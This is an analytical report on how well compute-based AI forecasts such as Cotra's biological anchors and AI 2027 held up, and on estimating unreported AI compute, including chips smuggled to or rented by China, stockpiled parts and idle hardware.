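In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI reported in "AI and Compute" that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year (own arithmetic). They thought the trend might continue in the short term but predicted no particular capability, so later events can test only what they said about compute.

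The trend broke almost immediately. The largest run on the chart was AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system of October 2017. If the trend had held, a record run 31 months later, when OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared, would have used more than 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much (own arithmetic). Growth over a longer period has been slower than that trend. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* puts growth in the training compute of notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010.

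Part of the early growth came from developers moving from a handful of chips per model to hundreds or thousands. They could repeat that jump only by spending far more money, so the early growth rate depended on the fact that they had started with so few chips.

### Biological anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published the most influential compute-based forecast. She wanted to predict when transformative AI would arrive, which she defines in AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as software that makes economic growth ten times faster. At that rate, the world economy would double every two and a half years instead of every 25.

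Her method has four steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra took several biological comparisons, or anchors, such as the computation a human brain performs and all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, and weighted them.
2. Lower that requirement each year to allow for algorithmic progress.
3. Project the largest affordable training run from spending and the price of compute.
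4. Find the year in which the affordable run exceeds the requirement.

With constant growth, the wait is

$$\text{years} = \frac{\log(\text{FLOP needed}/\text{FLOP of today's largest run})}{\log(\text{yearly growth of effective compute})}$$

Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold yearly growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. At those rates, a tenfold error in the requirement moves the date by one or two years (own arithmetic), so the odd-looking anchors, which drew most of the criticism, mattered less than the growth rates.

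According to the retrospective, Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, underestimated the growth of effective compute. They expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's later data imply 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and the price of compute were close, but they left out the growing length of training runs and put algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was nearer 200%.

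Cotra based the 30% mainly on one image-recognition paper with six data points. In that paper, the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, or fell by a factor of 1.7 a year (own arithmetic). She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't yet optimise for it directly, as they can for a narrow test. Even the unadjusted rate would have been much too low. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

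How much of the error in her forecast came from algorithms rather than physical compute depends on whose figures one uses. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update*, the 2025 re-run of Davidson's model on which the retrospective relies, gives the original growth in effective compute as about 2.5-fold a year and the updated growth as about 12-fold. If both sources assume algorithmic progress of 30% a year originally and 200% now, algorithms explain about three-quarters of the shortfall on the retrospective's figures but only a little over half on Crox's. The rest comes from physical compute, which on Crox's figures was expected to grow 1.9-fold a year and actually grew fourfold (own arithmetic).

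Crox's re-run also separates the effect of faster growth in inputs from the effect of assumptions about AI capability. Davidson's model originally dated full automation of the economy to about 2040. Faster growth in compute and algorithms alone moves the date to late 2034. Changing only the starting point, by assuming that AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, moves it to 2032. Both changes together give late 2028, and the average of Crox's scenarios is about 2030. The retrospective attributes the whole move to 2030 to Epoch AI's growth rates, but they account for only about half of it. The other half depends on the 2.5% assumption, which Crox admits is hard to ground in evidence.

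Another input was wrong in the opposite direction. Based on the scaling laws of 2020, Cotra assumed that the data needed to train a model grow with the 0.8 power of its size. Readers of her 2022 update noted that later work found data should grow in proportion to size. A model ten times as large would then need ten times the data instead of 6.3 times, and so about 1.6 times as much compute as her assumption implied (own arithmetic). Others replied that the same finding might let a model much smaller than the brain match it.

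*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives Cotra's original forecast as about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In 2022 she raised the 2036 probability to 35% and moved her median to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Her main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility that training on short tasks would be enough, and surprisingly fast progress. These reasons concern what a given amount of compute can achieve more than how much compute would be available.

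Nobody can score Cotra's 2050 date yet. The retrospective calls it implausible because current opinion favours the late 2020s to the 2040s, but that opinion is also a forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before. That definition differs from Cotra's, but the survey shows that her date was not far from what many specialists believed as late as 2023.

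The retrospective also suggests that correcting one or two inputs would have fixed the forecast. A reader of Astral Codex Ten objected that if Cotra had started with a higher rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else to keep a reasonable-sounding date. No one can rule this out, because a model with several uncertain inputs allows such adjustments.

### The compute forecast behind AI 2027

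In AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The scenario's chip figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). They are unusually easy to check because the paper gives totals for the world, for named companies and for individual training runs.

| Quantity | Dean's figure | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2024 | 8.5 million H100e | 6.9 million |
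| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | 20–21 million sold, about 16 million running |
| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | about 53 million sold, if growth stays at 2.6-fold |
| Leading company, late 2025 | 1.6 million | 1.74 million (OpenAI) |
| xAI, end of 2025 | 1.5 million | 0.62 million |
| Largest training run, to February 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) |

The company figures in the middle column combine Dean's shares and yearly additions, and the 53 million extends the rough mid-2026 estimate given earlier (own arithmetic).

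Dean's forecast of the world total for 2025 was very accurate, falling between Epoch AI's estimates of the chips sold and the chips running, but two errors partly cancelled out. His starting figure was about a quarter higher than Epoch AI's, though some of that difference may come from chips that Epoch AI's database leaves out. He also expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold in 2025, when it roughly tripled (own arithmetic). By the end of 2026, his underestimate of growth should outweigh his high starting figure, and his forecast of 40 million looks about a quarter too low.

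Dean built the forecast from the capacity of factories that make wafers, memory and packaging. Simply extrapolating the previous year's growth would have done as well for 2025. He estimates that the stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million in 2024, and another year of growth at that rate gives 18 million (this report's arithmetic). The forecast's accuracy for 2025 is therefore no evidence that modelling the supply chain works better than extrapolation.

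The forecast was less reliable for individual companies. OpenAI's fleet was close to the size Dean expected for the leader, but xAI's was less than half the size he predicted. He had based the xAI forecast on an announcement that the company would spend about $30 billion on AI servers in 2025. Google had an estimated 5.0 million H100e, more than the forecast of about 4.0 million (own arithmetic).

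The largest error was in the size of the training run. Dean assumed that the leading company would put 40% of its compute into training one flagship model, including both pretraining and reinforcement learning. This implies a run eight times the size of Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4 (own arithmetic). OpenAI, the company he had in mind, reduced the size of its main training run with GPT-5. A forecaster could therefore be right about the world's chips and nearly right about the leading company's compute, but still misjudge the model's training compute by close to a factor of ten.

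The accuracy of that comparison depends on estimates of secret training runs. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a best guess, with "extremely wide uncertainty", that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's by early 2026.

### How the authors graded the rest

The same review found that, overall, the quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the pace predicted in the scenario. Compute was mostly on pace, except for the largest run. Seven of the 15 graded predictions were about compute, so counting each prediction equally raises the mean to 75% and the median to 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers the 65% figure because it considers compute less informative than direct signs of capability. It writes that most of its uncertainty about timelines is about what a given amount of compute achieves.

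The 65% isn't a score for capability alone, since it also includes revenue and company valuations. The separate capability measures give a mixed picture:

- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%.
- The speed-up that AI tools give to AI research was behind pace, mostly because the authors lowered their estimate of where it had started.
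- METR's time horizon at 80% reliability grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

The time-horizon result can count as a success or a failure, depending on which curve is used to score it. A strict scorer would use the faulty curve, because that is the one readers saw in 2025. The corrected curve is a better test of the reasoning behind the model, but the authors identified it after the fact.

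On either reading, compute kept up with the scenario better than capability did. The authors graded their own predictions, but they published the predictions and resolutions in a spreadsheet that others can check. Their next test may be hard to settle, because the central trajectory puts the 80% horizon at about three working weeks by the end of 2026, and METR has said that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

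AI 2027 also contains a forecast about the United States and China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* starts from an American share of 75% of advanced chips and a Chinese share of 15%, projects that those shares will hold through 2027, and concludes that China will stay three to six months behind through 2028. Based on the customs figures, the compute gap was closer to sevenfold than to the fivefold gap those shares imply, and China's recent lag of six to seven months is at or just above the top of the forecast range.

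Both errors are in the same direction, as expected if compute drives the lag. But the forecast combined a fivefold compute gap with a lag of only a few months by assuming that China would gather most of its chips into one national project from 2026. Chinese chips remain divided among competing companies. Distillation may have kept the lag short instead, in which case the forecast came close for a different reason than the one given.

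### Spending on data centres

Capital spending is easier to forecast than chips, because companies announce their plans and report the results every quarter. In February 2026, Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend a total of $155.1 billion in the first quarter. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that they spent $156.1 billion, an error of less than 1%. A forecast that repeated the previous quarter's $140.6 billion would have been 10% too low (own arithmetic).

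Epoch AI says first-quarter spending puts the companies on trend to spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. One quarter is weak evidence for either figure. To reach $770 billion, the companies would have to average $205 billion a quarter for the rest of the year, 31% more than they spent in the first quarter (own arithmetic).

Even a perfect spending forecast leaves the compute uncertain, because chip prices change and part of the money pays for buildings.

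### What surveys and tournaments add

The largest scored set of short-term forecasts comes from a survey for 2025 run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that 421 people took part. The table gives the median forecast for the best score at the end of the year, and the last column divides the predicted gain by the actual gain (own arithmetic).

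| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including o3 | Median forecast | Result | Predicted gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.96 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.77 |

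Two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. The miss on SWE-bench Verified resembles AI 2027's. Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions had held scores down, but an OpenAI audit in February 2026 found tests that reject correct solutions in at least 59% of the 138 problems it examined. That is about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16% (own arithmetic), so a model that simply solved the problems well may have been unable to score 88%. The flawed tests can't explain why the best score was only 74.5% in mid-2025.

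The survey didn't ask about compute. The reasons forecasters gave, as Epoch AI describes them, were mostly about past scores, how well reasoning models suited a test and how hard laboratories would optimise for it. Their good forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath therefore don't support forecasting from chips. They also underestimated revenue, expecting $16 billion a year for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined when the figure reached $30.4 billion. Revenue pays for chips, so a compute forecast based on their expectations would probably have been too low.

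In forecasts for the coming year, people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later, and Cotra came third. Forecasting a year ahead may be quite a different skill from predicting a date decades away, and the second skill has hardly been tested.

Forecasters without a special interest in AI safety have also underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records on other subjects) gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced reaching it in July 2025. Events with an 8.6% chance sometimes happen, so we can't conclude from this one question that the specialists were badly calibrated.

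Questions about compute itself attract less interest. The forecasting site Metaculus opened *What will be the total AI compute capacity on January 1, 2028?* (2025) in September 2025, with possible answers ranging from under 15 million to over 200 million. The question still had no forecasts in October.

### Were those who got compute right also right about capability?

AI 2027 is the best case for comparing compute and capability forecasts because it made both in detail. It was right about the world's chips in 2025 but too optimistic about software repair and, on its published curve, about the time horizon. Cotra underestimated growth in compute and probably put transformative AI too late, which would be an error in the same direction. Algorithmic progress contributed more to her timing error than compute did. The survey's forecasters came close on two capability tests without forecasting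 compute.

For the compute that was available, Cotra seems to have predicted too little capability and AI 2027 too much. A forecaster therefore can't fix these errors with a standard correction, because one that improves either forecast would make the other worse.

These examples are also a poor sample, because people tend to revisit famous forecasts, and bold, vivid or early forecasts are more likely to become famous. Hundreds of duller ones may have been more accurate. The famous ones aren't independent either, since Davidson built on Cotra's model and Crox on Davidson's. Nearly all assessments of the compute predictions rely on Epoch AI's estimates, so a large error in those estimates would affect nearly all of them.

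The AI Futures Project measured progress against its own scenario, Astral Codex Ten compared Cotra's inputs with later estimates, and Epoch AI compared the survey's medians with outcomes. None of them checked whether a forecast that used compute was more accurate than a naive baseline that extrapolated from past capability.

The time horizon allows a rough comparison. It was about 40 minutes in January 2025. At the long-run trend at the time, doubling every seven months, it would have reached 80 minutes by August (own arithmetic), but it was over two hours. AI 2027's corrected trajectory, which assumed faster growth, came closer to the pace of 2025. A naive forecaster who extended only the faster trend since 2024 would also have come closer. The advantage came from expecting an acceleration, which didn't require the chip totals.

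Sarma and colleagues propose that independent bodies test influential compute-based forecasting models as rigorously as researchers test climate and economic models, by comparing predictions with outcomes as they arrive. One prediction now due for such a test is Epoch AI's May 2025 projection of about 30 notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. Anyone scoring it will first have to decide which models to count, because the leading laboratories no longer publish how much compute they use.

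## How much compute goes unreported?

Most unreported compute is already counted in the world total, about 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, because Nvidia records a sale whoever ends up with the chip. Outsiders mostly lack information about who uses the chips and whether they are running. This gap matters most for China. According to the most detailed estimate, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad supply about half of the country's compute, and no company reports either.

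The table gives a rough size for each kind of unreported reserve, meaning compute that someone holds or rents but that public figures leave out or don't attribute to anyone. Figures are for the end of 2025 unless another date is given. Some rows overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice.

| Reserve | Estimate, H100e | Range | Place in public totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips smuggled into China | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Included, and listed separately since April 2026 |
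| Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | about 1 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Included under the cloud company |
| Huawei's leftover memory, if built into chips | 215,000 | about 115,000–315,000 | Left out until Huawei ships the chips |
| Amazon's early deliveries, August 2026 | about 250,000 | idle share unknown | Included as sold |
| Chips from smaller Chinese makers | 160,000 | none published | Left out |
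| Nvidia chips with no named owner | about 3 million | none published | Included under "Other" |
| Classified government systems | none published | none published | Included if the chips came from a tracked maker |

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) bases its estimate on two kinds of evidence. The first is a list of alleged cases from indictments and press investigations, totaling about 282,000 H100e. Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for nearly 90% of that total (own arithmetic). Courts haven't ruled on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

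Most smuggling probably goes undetected. Partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, with a range of 10% to 80%. That assumption alone would raise the 282,000 figure to 1.1 million (own arithmetic). Discounts for false allegations and chips that never arrived lower the median estimate to about 530,000.

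The second kind of evidence comes from the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the estimated number of sellers by the volume each one handles, which gives a median of 700,000. It then averages the two estimates and gets 660,000, or 3% of the world's stock. The average has a narrower interval than either estimate. This narrowing assumes that the two estimates have independent errors, but Epoch AI acknowledges that both probably count some of the same chips.

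Other estimates are similar, though they share sources. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, used that figure to build its own estimate of 452,000 H100e through 2025, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. A single news story can also change an estimate substantially, as when ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro indictment.

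Smuggling changes who holds chips but not how many exist. Epoch AI added smuggled chips to its ownership data on 30 April 2026 and assumes they came from Nvidia's smaller customers. On that assumption, about a fifth of the chips with no named owner are probably in China (this report's calculation).

### Chips rented abroad

Only the cloud companies know how much compute Chinese firms rent from them. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower bound comes from publicly reported arrangements. For the upper bound, King starts with the 20 million H100e sold and removes chips that belong to Chinese owners or to companies without a cloud business. Removing the chips used by American frontier laboratories leaves about 11 million, which King then reduces to 9 million.

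The upper bound would require Chinese companies to rent every available chip. King thinks the true figure is probably close to the lower bound. ChinaTalk's simulation, which adds an allowance for undiscovered deals, gives about 1 million.

Individual deals are small by comparison. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, reports that in December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. That is about 38,000 H100e, so 18 such deals would reach King's lower bound (own arithmetic). The largest uncertainty in ChinaTalk's simulation is a single cluster in Johor, Malaysia, which Oracle operates for ByteDance.

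Carnegie reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data over long distances. This objection seems weak, because the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other and can all be in one data centre.

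### Stockpiled parts

A company can also hold compute as parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reported that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC, and that China had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two dies and eight memory stacks, so the dies would be enough for about 1.45 million chips and the memory for about 1.6 million (own arithmetic).

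Huawei has since used much of this stockpile. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the memory, or 10.4 million stacks, and that a fifth of its chips failed in packaging. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. The remaining stacks would supply

$$\frac{\left(10.4\ \text{million} - \dfrac{300{,}000\times4 + 610{,}000\times8}{0.8}\right)\times 0.8}{8} \approx 280{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

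At ChinaTalk's conversion rate, those chips equal about 215,000 H100e. A modest error in Huawei's estimated share of the memory causes a large error in the remainder, which would be enough for only 150,000 chips if the share were 70% and for 410,000 if it were 90% (own arithmetic).

Epoch AI expects that in 2026 Huawei will use up the stockpile and the memory smuggled in during 2025. Together they could supply 430,000 chips, which would provide more than a third of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce that year (own arithmetic). ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* also reports that much of Huawei's current output still relies on the TSMC dies.

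Counting stockpiled parts can still lead to a bad production forecast. Patel and colleagues expected the memory shortage to keep Huawei's production below 1 million chips in 2026. Epoch AI now expects 1.5 million, because Huawei designed a version of its next chip that uses slower but more plentiful memory. That version makes up half of the expected total.

### Chips that nobody has switched on

In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in (TechRadar, *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*). The best figures come from Amazon. *What are dark GPUs* (Singh, 2026) describes internal emails, first reported by Business Insider, in which Amazon's cloud division expected $5 billion of Nvidia GB300 racks in August 2026 and about $3 billion a month after that. Amazon stored some of the racks in warehouses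 because its data centres lacked power.

At about $50,000 per chip, including its share of the rack, $5 billion buys 100,000 chips, or roughly 250,000 H100e. A full rack of 72 chips needs up to 142 kilowatts, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Is Buying Billions in AI Chips It Can't Turn On*, so the August deliveries alone could need nearly 200 megawatts (own arithmetic). IBTimes UK also notes that the emails don't show that all of the racks were idle. Amazon says it is good practice to keep finished equipment close to where it will be installed.

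Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI boom, thinks that chips worth $200 billion to $300 billion may be in storage or without power across the whole industry, according to Infobae's *Amazon guarda en depósitos servidores de IA por USD 5.000 millones* (2026). At the same price per chip, that is 10 to 15 million H100e, or between a quarter and two-fifths of everything sold by September 2026.

Zitron's estimate is roughly what a normal deployment lag would produce, although it sounds extreme. His range would result if every chip waited four to six months between sale and first use (own arithmetic), which is within the one to two quarters that Epoch AI considers plausible. A forecaster who already allows for the lag would subtract these chips twice by also applying Zitron's estimate.

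Well-run companies may have far fewer idle chips. Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 71,000 undeployed H100e at the end of 2025, or 8% of its fleet (own arithmetic). This estimate assumes that CoreWeave buys chips about five weeks before it needs them, and nobody has counted the actual chips. Nvidia also held $21 billion of inventory at that time, which the public totals exclude. Companies value inventory at cost and include unfinished products, so this sum can't be converted into a chip count using the usual chip prices.

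### Chips without a count or a named owner

Companies that design chips for their own use rarely say how many they have. Google's TPUs are the largest case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts them at almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That interval is 1.4 million wide, more than twice the median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China.

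The totals exclude Meta's MTIA chips, but the effect is probably small. Even 500,000 of them, at a fifth of an H100 each, would equal only 100,000 H100e (own arithmetic). Chips from Chinese makers such as Alibaba's T-Head, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon are also missing, and their effect is probably small too. By ChinaTalk's figures, the makers that Epoch AI doesn't track have sold just over a million chips, equal to only about 160,000 H100e (own arithmetic).

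The Nvidia chips listed under "Other" are a larger gap, at about 3 million H100e (own arithmetic). Few of their owners have disclosed anything, although Tesla reported 120,000 H100e for training in September 2025. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had overstated "Other" by about 1 million H100e because it had not subtracted Oracle's chips properly. The error was larger than the median estimate for smuggling and had added 5% to the world total.

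There is no public estimate of the compute in classified systems. If a government buys chips from Nvidia or AMD, the totals include the sale, either under "Other" or under the cloud company that runs the system. A secret American programme could therefore be large without changing the world total. China's military could also use domestic chips from makers that nobody tracks closely, though their low output limits how much compute this could add.

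### Two counts of China's compute

In April 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's total compute on consecutive days. In the first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria added up every source of supply.

| Source | Median, H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
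| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The low and high ends of the total's interval are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, which assumes that all four estimates are wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million (own arithmetic). The medians are still uncertain, especially for the smuggled and rented chips, and Zakaria says he is confident only of the order of magnitude.

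The total also depends on whether it includes rented chips. Without them, China has about 1.8 million H100e, or 9% of the world's stock (own arithmetic). Epoch AI describes its estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e as roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million (own arithmetic).

A Chinese government figure allows another rough check. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to an official speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 × 10^21 operations per second at the end of 2025. If these are 16-bit operations, the total equals 1.6 million H100e, slightly below Zakaria's count without rented chips. If they are 8-bit operations, the total is only 0.8 million (own arithmetic).

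Nick Corvino made the second estimate, also under the title *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by asking how much compute China's AI systems need. It has four steps:

1. Running all of China's AI services, from chatbots to surveillance, takes about 237,000 H100e working continuously.
2. Chips that serve users are busy about 55% of the time, so these services need about 431,000.
3. Training requires 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80% utilisation, that takes another 128,000, for a total of about 558,000.
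4. Only 20% of China's fleet is in operation at any moment, so the whole fleet is about 2.8 million.

ChinaTalk says that Zakaria and Corvino compared their results only after finishing, and that the agreement suggests they may be on the right track. But the last step divides the demand estimate by 20%, which multiplies it by five, and the 20% comes from conversations and commonly quoted ranges. Corvino considers anything from 10% to 30% plausible. At 10% the fleet would be 5.6 million H100e, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million, so the demand estimate would have been compatible with almost any supply estimate in Zakaria's range.

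The calculation may also count idle time twice, because Step 2 already allows for idle time on chips that serve users. If the 20% means the share of all chips working at a given moment, Corvino should have applied it to the compute in use, which is 237,000 H100e for services and an average of 34,000 for training. The fleet would then be about 1.4 million H100e, half the published figure (own arithmetic).

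Reaching 2.8 million requires four out of five Chinese chips to be out of service, for example in reserve, in transit or not yet online. That is hard to reconcile with Chinese companies paying high prices for compute abroad, although some of the idle chips could be too slow or too poorly connected to be useful.

Several of the workload estimates are also guesses. Corvino puts government surveillance, military-adjacent AI and industrial systems at 45,000 H100e. He has the least confidence in this number because there is almost no public information about military use. For training, he took the chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model and raised them by half, because he assumed that Chinese laboratories understate their compute use.

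Together, the two estimates make a total of 10 million H100e look unlikely, but they don't make 2.8 million much more certain than the supply count alone does.

### Models that outsiders can't test

Capability figures have a similar gap because public indexes mostly cover released models. The clearest case from 2026 is Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview. Counting this one model noticeably changes Anthropic's apparent pace of progress.

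ChinaTalk estimates that private use adds about two months to the American lead, which suggests the usual size of this gap. At the recent rate of about 15 ECI points a year, two months equals 2.5 points (own arithmetic). That is similar to the measurement error for a single new model, but the gap always has the same sign, so collecting more public scores doesn't remove it.

Some large models are never released, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, and a laboratory may withhold a model because it disappointed. Forecasters therefore can't assume that every large run without a public result produced a hidden advance. Compute totals still include the chips used for these runs.

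### What disclosure and monitoring could add

Outsiders can estimate a company's compute more precisely when it reports its power capacity often. CoreWeave published its capacity every quarter in 2025, and the top of Epoch AI's estimate range for its running fleet is 6% above the bottom. OpenAI publishes yearly figures, and the top of its range is about 75% above the bottom (own arithmetic). Quarterly figures help because analysts can match each addition to the chips on sale at the time.

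The narrow interval assumes that CoreWeave's figures exclude cooling. Power figures also don't show who rents the chips. Google and Meta could reduce the uncertainty more than anyone else by reporting the capacity assigned to their AI laboratories.

Many developers don't report the hardware used for their models. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Among notable laboratories, only Zhipu mentioned Huawei's chips in its training documentation, although press reports say that DeepSeek has used them too. Counts based on such documents will therefore understate how much Chinese developers rely on domestic chips.

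The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to record the compute used in training and share that record with regulators on request. They must also notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Regulators can learn the size of individual training runs, which forecasters currently have to guess, but the public doesn't automatically see these figures. The figures also don't cover all of a company's chips or the compute it uses to serve customers.

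California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act both apply to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so coverage shows only that a training run exceeded that threshold. SB 53 is more useful for finding unreleased models, because it requires large developers to give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries needn't include a compute total.

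Satellite images and permits can reveal a large data centre before its owner discloses it, but Epoch AI notes that the sites it tracks hold only a minority of the world's AI compute. The method misses chips spread across many ordinary buildings, and it can't show whether racks like Amazon's are running or in a warehouse.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, proposed requiring exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Such data could help trace chips like those imported by Megaspeed. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own checks found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Location data could show where the other 50,000 went. Without it, Epoch AI has to allow for the possibility that any number of them, including none, reached China. Location data would not help with chips sold before the feature existed, Chinese-made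 chips, or chips that are in the right place but rented to someone else.

**Export licences.** The US government learns from licence applications who the buyer is and how many chips they want. In May 2026, King reported that Nvidia couldn't sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and that licences for the older H200 were reportedly capped at 75,000 chips per customer. Renting the same chips abroad was legal and needed no licence. The rule of 16 November changed this for foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. Officials should now learn about the largest arrangements, but not about smaller ones or chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States.

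**Customer checks.** Requiring cloud companies to identify their customers and report how much compute they rent would close more of the reporting gap. The US Commerce Department proposed a rule of this kind in January 2024, and ChinaTalk argues for adopting one. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

Their answers could replace King's range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e with something close to a count, which no other measure here could do. Customers might still rent through subsidiaries or resellers, so the checks would have to identify who ultimately uses the chips. The checks would also have to cover smaller cloud companies, whose business with Chinese customers is the least understood part of the market, according to ChinaTalk.

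## How do unreported reserves distort a forecast?

Hidden compute distorts the world trend only when the hidden share changes. It can more severely distort a forecast for one company or country, whose true compute may be several times what outsiders can count.

### When the hidden share changes

Let *T* be true compute and *h* the share of it that public figures miss. Reported compute *R* is then

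$$R = T(1-h)$$

If the figures miss 20% every year, every total is 20% too low but the growth rate is right. If the share changes over *n* years, yearly growth is off by a factor that depends only on the first and last values:

$$\text{true growth} = \text{reported growth}\times\left(\frac{1-h_{\text{start}}}{1-h_{\text{end}}}\right)^{1/n}$$

The table applies this to reported growth of 3.0-fold a year over two years. The last column uses the earlier conversion of 29 ECI points per tenfold increase in chips (own arithmetic).

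| Hidden share, start to end | True yearly growth | Error in ECI points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 10% | 3.0× | 0 |
| 10% to 30% | 3.4× | 1.6 too low |
| 10% to 50% | 4.0× | 3.7 too low |
| 30% to 10% | 2.6× | 1.6 too high |

The last row resembles the late entry of some chip makers into Epoch AI's sales data.

An error of 1.6 points a year is well within the uncertainty of about four points in a single year's measured gain. The hidden share of the world total is also unlikely to be close to 30%. A 30% share at the end of 2025 would have required about 9 million hidden H100e, nearly twice Google's fleet, on top of the 20 to 21 million counted (own arithmetic). World trends are therefore fairly robust to moderate hiding.

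### Misjudging a single actor

An actor that hides two-thirds of its compute has three times what it reports. If each tenfold increase in compute adds 29 ECI points, a forecaster who relies on the reported figure would underrate the actor's capability by 14 points, or about 11 months of progress at the recent rate (own arithmetic).

That is an upper bound, because the 29-point conversion counts everything that improved after April 2024, including algorithms, as an effect of the chips. A laboratory that secretly has three times the chips doesn't also get next year's methods. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a 15-point yearly gain is 12.8 points per tenfold increase in effective compute, so tripling the chips adds 6 points, or five months of progress. If it grows 50-fold a year, tripling the chips adds only 4 points (own arithmetic).

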